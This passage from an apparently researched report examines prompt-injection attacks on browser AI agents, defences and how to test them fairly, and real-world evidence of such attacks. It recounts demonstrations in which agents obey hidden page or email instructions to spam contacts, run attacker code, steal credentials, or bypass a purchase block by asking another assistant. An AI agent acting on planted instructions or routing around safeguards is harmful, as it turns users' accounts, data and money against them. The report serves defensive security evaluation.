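How much Progent hinders agents is less clear. In Narisetty and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The small model in those tests also wrote Progent's rules, and may have written them badly. Ma and colleagues found that Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points when there was no attack.

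These limits may be harder to apply in a browser. A rule can easily distinguish a function that sends money from one that reads a balance, but a web agent does both by clicking, so the harness needs information about what each button does. It can more easily restrict which sites and accounts the agent can use, as the proposed same-origin rules and the logged-out mode in Atlas do.

### User confirmation

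When no fixed rule can determine whether an action is safe, the agent can ask the user. OpenAI advises people to check the action and the information the agent is about to share. Atlas also had a "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) describes as a way to keep users aware and in control while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

User confirmation requires no detector and lets an agent act on outside text when the user agrees. But the more often the agent asks, the less work it saves and the more likely people are to approve without reading. Attackers can also try to deceive the user, for example by making a transfer look like a hotel deposit. None of the benchmarks described here measures how often real users notice a bad request. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers avoided the question by simulating a user who approved everything, and adaptive attacks still succeeded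 in only about 0.5–4.2% of cases. This test is useful for any defence that relies on confirmation because it shows how much protection remains when the user isn't paying attention.

### Attackers with too much access

A weak defence can look strong if it is tested only against fixed attacks. Testing against an unrealistically powerful attacker can also mislead, because even a useful defence may then look worthless. Suppose each attack attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding against one agent and a 0.1% chance against another, with each attempt independent. After ten attempts, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success against the first agent and a 1% chance against the second. After 10,000 attempts, both chances are almost 100%. A test that reported only the result after 10,000 attempts would hide the hundredfold difference in the success rate per attempt.

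Some attackers in these studies have information that real attackers would lack. OpenAI's attacker reads the agent's private reasoning, which helps OpenAI find weaknesses before outsiders do but would make its success rate a poor estimate of what outsiders can do. MUZZLE reads the messages between the agent and its language model while developing an attack. That is easy when the agent is open-source software on the attacker's own computer, and probably much harder when it runs on the vendor's servers. Ma and colleagues' attacker learns only how many times an injection succeeded. They point out that someone redirecting payments could count the payments that arrive but not the failed attempts.

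Restricting the attacker too much would also be a mistake. Someone planning an attack on a commercial agent can often subscribe to it and practise privately. Attacks can also transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and tried them unchanged on two other models with the same defences. The pop-ups succeeded in 84–95% of runs, depending on the model and the type of agent. It is also reasonable to assume that attackers know how a defence works, because the design may be public or may leak, though this gives them much less than being able to read every internal message would.

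### What a fair test would report

In a fair test, researchers would state where the attacker can put content, what the attacker knows about the defence and what the attacker learns from each attempt. They would also report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, so that readers could choose the figure that matches the threat they face. A hotelier posting reviews under a real business name may get only a few attempts before the booking site closes the account, while a criminal practising on a private copy of the system may get thousands.

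Researchers should also test the same model with and without the defence, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues report that only 0.3% of fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had no defence, so any defence added to it would have seemed nearly perfect. If developers retrain a defence on the attacks that beat it, the attacker should get another chance to adapt.

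Evaluations should report a defence's drawbacks alongside the success rates. Narisetty and colleagues recommend reporting how many tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval and how much extra computing the defence requires. AdaptiveVPI adds the rate of false alarms on harmless pages. With these figures, someone choosing a booking agent could see that the retrained WARD detector stopped every attack in the test but would also interrupt many ordinary searches.

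## Tests on released products and evidence of real attacks

Most benchmarks test agents on imitation websites. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent also needs to know whether attacks work on released products, whether criminals attempt these attacks, and whether anyone has lost money or data as a result.

### Four levels of evidence

Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling agents to pay a deposit to a fraudster. Evidence about this attack could be of four kinds:

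- **Laboratory result:** Researchers measure how often the attack works under controlled conditions, usually on websites they built.
- **Demonstration on a released product:** Researchers make the attack work on a product that people use, with its safeguards switched on, but aim it at their own accounts.
- **Attempt on the live web:** Somebody finds the hidden text on a public page that no researcher put there as a test.
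- **Confirmed loss:** A traveller's agent pays the deposit, and records show that the hidden text caused the payment.

These levels support different conclusions. A laboratory test can estimate a success rate, while a demonstration may show only that the attack worked once. An attempt shows that somebody wanted the attack to work, but a page containing the attack could stay online for years without affecting any agent.

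### Developers' own figures

Developers' tests of their own agents are laboratory tests, even when the agent is a released product. For example, Anthropic measured an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in its Chrome extension. The company used techniques known to be effective, so its attacks may be stronger than most attacks an agent meets on the web, but they can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Even with a 0.08% chance per independent attempt, an attacker would have a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

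OpenAI's post on hardening Atlas gives no success rate. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that injection isn't a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Neither post can be compared with Anthropic's percentage.

Comparing two companies' attack success rates wouldn't show which product is safer, because the companies choose their own attacks and allow different numbers of attempts. A company with a more skilled attack team could report a worse figure for an equally safe product. A fair ranking would require an outside tester to run the same adaptive attacker against every product.

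### Zenity's demonstrations

In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on several agentic browsers at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* describes one in which the researchers asked ChatGPT Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The agent followed hidden instructions on the linked page, opened the user's signed-in WhatsApp account and sent the same message to every contact.

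Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim never clicks anything malicious, but the victim does have to give the agent a task that leads it to the planted text. The attacker's instructions blend with the user's real request, which Zenity calls "intent collision," much like the "task-aligned" injections that Shapira and colleagues tested. The message also asked the contacts to sign up for the newsletter, so the attack could have spread further, but only through contacts whose own agents followed the link.

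In another experiment, Atlas added a shipping address to a signed-in Amazon account and put a tablet in the cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's built-in shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did so without any injected text. A rule that restricts what an agent may click can fail this way whenever another assistant on the page can perform the same action.

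SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports a third attack, on Claude's Chrome extension. The attacker sent an email containing invisible instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent messages, the agent ran the attacker's code in the user's signed-in session. The code copied the inbox and could share every file in the user's Google Drive. The researchers also took over Slack and X accounts by requesting a sign-in or password reset and having the agent watch Gmail for the verification code. An agent with email access may therefore put other accounts at risk, even if the user never lets it open them.

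Zenity found more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Depending on the product, an attacker could reach local files, password managers or accounts, or make purchases without approval. The researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the products they tested. Neither Gulf News nor SecurityWeek reports how many attempts the attacks took, so the success rate may be low.

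### LayerX and the false game

LayerX, another security company, demonstrated an attack called BioShocking on six agentic browsers and extensions. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the malicious page was disguised as a game that rewarded deliberately wrong answers, then presented stealing login credentials as the next step. All six agents opened the user's code repository, copied the credentials and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a violation of its rules.

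The attack resembles a jailbreak, but a third party supplies the fiction and the agent has access to real accounts. LayerX had put the "credentials" in a harmless text file, so nobody lost anything, but the test shows that the agents would take data out of a signed-in account.

### Attacks that need a malicious extension

Some demonstrations assume that the attacker already has software in the victim's browser. BragJack, for example, uses a malicious extension to manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. Ofonagoro (2026) reported the attack in September in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*.

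Another attack of this type targeted Claude's extension, which waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check whether the click came from a person. According to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*, the company Manifold Security showed that another extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as more severe when the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently.

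An attacker who has installed a browser extension may still gain from taking over the browser's AI agent, because browsers limit what each extension can do and the agent may have powers that the extension lacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw that let an extension with only basic permissions take over the Gemini panel in Chrome. The extension could then have used the camera and microphone, taken screenshots of any site and read local files. This is another confused deputy problem, in which the extension uses the panel's permissions to do things it isn't allowed to do itself.

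These attacks still require more of the attacker than planting a review does. They also pose less risk to people who install few extensions, whereas an injection could reach any user whose agent reads text written by strangers.

### Who found the flaws and who fixed them

The companies that demonstrate these attacks usually sell protection against them. Zenity sells security for AI agents and has raised $125 million, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*. Akamai, which acquired LayerX, advertises that it can restrict what people do with browsers such as Comet. These companies have a reason to publicise their most alarming results and leave out failed attempts, but that is no reason to think they invented the results. University of Washington researchers also demonstrated data theft on Atlas, and one of them, David Kohlbrenner, concluded that browser agents "aren't ready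 for the public".

The table shows how vendors responded to Zenity and LayerX. The responses to LayerX come from LayerX itself.

| Product | Finder | Reported to vendor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Zenity | January 2026 | Acknowledged, with later updates to Atlas's protections |
| Claude's Chrome extension | Zenity | December 2025 and January 2026 | Classified as "informative" |
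| ChatGPT Atlas | LayerX | October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | LayerX | October 2025 | Closed without action |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | LayerX | October 2025 | No response |
| Claude's Chrome extension | LayerX | January 2026 | Attempted fix that failed |

SecurityWeek described Zenity's findings on Atlas and Claude as unpatched in August. OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and the same protections now cover browsing in its ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true, since better protection might stop many injections without removing the weakness Zenity exploited. OpenAI shut down Atlas within days of the presentation, so the demonstration doesn't show how well browsing in the ChatGPT app resists injections.

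A fix can completely close an ordinary software flaw, such as the one in the Gemini panel, which Google fixed before Unit 42 published its findings. Fixes for prompt injection can be incomplete, because a vendor can block LayerX's game and still leave the agent open to an injection that uses a different story.

### Planted instructions on the live web

In March 2026, Unit 42 published *Fooling AI Agents*, an analysis of injections it had detected on public websites. The table groups its 12 numbered cases by what the planted text was meant to make an AI system do.

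| Aim of the planted text | Cases | Unit 42's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Delete data or crash the system | 2 | Critical |
| Reveal sensitive information | 1 | Critical |
| Make a payment, donation or subscription | 4 | High |
| Promote a fake betting site | 1 | High |
| Favour a job candidate or a business | 2 | Medium |
| Produce useless or very long output | 2 | Low |

The payment cases included one attempt to make an agent transfer $5,000 and another to make it buy a pair of running shoes. Both would work only on an agent that can operate a browser or payment system. Other cases targeted different systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

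Unit 42 also describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" designed to get past an AI system that reviews adverts. The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in several ways so that at least one might reach the model. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

The severity ratings reflect the attacker's intent rather than the likely outcome. A hidden comment with instructions to delete an agent's database is rated critical even if no agent that reads the page has a database. In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and bypassing content moderation (9.5%). The most common method was plain visible text (37.8%), so many attackers did not try to hide their instructions.

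Google searched a much larger collection, Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2–3 billion web pages a month. It looked for well-known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches by intent, and checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, requests for AI systems to stay away, and harmless guidance for summaries. One site contained an injection meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading.

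A few of the injections were meant to steal data, and one example was plainly a website author's experiment. Others were instructions for AI assistants to delete the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google found few signs that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

That finding may partly reflect the search method. A scan for familiar phrases will mostly find authors who use them, and the archive leaves out most social media, where Zenity's attack began. The scan also could not count deceptive pages or false claims that contain no instructions. Google detected 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but doesn't say how many there were, so the rise could involve very few pages.

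Google's description of experiments with limited sophistication fits the evidence, including most of Unit 42's own, better than two more alarming accounts. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using injection as a weapon, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling with traps for agents. Even a request for money can be ambiguous. The text on the running-shoe page calls the purchase a test that the agent must not fail, which could be a thief's pretext or a researcher's honest description.

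### Confirmed losses

Neither Unit 42 nor Google identifies anyone who lost money or data because a web agent followed planted text. Both examined web pages rather than what agents did after reading them, so they were very unlikely to find such victims.

Microsoft came closer to documenting real harm when it investigated malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge that copied the branding and permission prompts of legitimate ones and collected data about people's browsing. In some cases, agentic browsers downloaded these extensions without the user's explicit approval, which Microsoft attributes to their convincing names and descriptions. Real attackers had therefore deceived real agents, apparently without injecting any instructions. The investigation doesn't establish that a particular user lost data this way, but it makes attacks such as BragJack more plausible because an agent might itself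 download the extension that the attacker needs.

Lists of incidents can make losses seem better documented than they are. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), treats Zenity's WhatsApp demonstration as harm that had already happened, but also calls it a proof of concept. Another, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), concerns a flaw that the company Radware found and OpenAI patched in December 2025. Its summary claims that attackers had stolen data before the patch, but without a named victim or an investigation to support the claim, this is not a confirmed loss. Language models write these summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view.

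Better-documented harms, such as the spam from Chris Boyd's agent and a developer's loss of about $2,500 to unsafe code, don't show an agent obeying planted instructions.

Successful attacks may be rare. Google argues that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and that AI systems have often been too unreliable to carry out a malicious action even when an injection worked. Agentic browsers also have a modest number of users, according to Gulf News, partly because they are slow. A criminal can still reach far more people with an ordinary phishing email. Google expects successful attacks to become more common as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work.

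Losses may also occur without anyone recognising the cause. A payment made through an agent comes from the user's browser and account, so a bank may record it as ordinary card fraud or a purchase the customer forgot. The hidden text can disappear from the page before anyone investigates. To confirm the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read before it paid, and the user may not have kept one.

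Factual harm is even less likely to appear in a list of losses. A traveller whose agent relied on a false review still gets a valid booking, so they have no reason to report anything.
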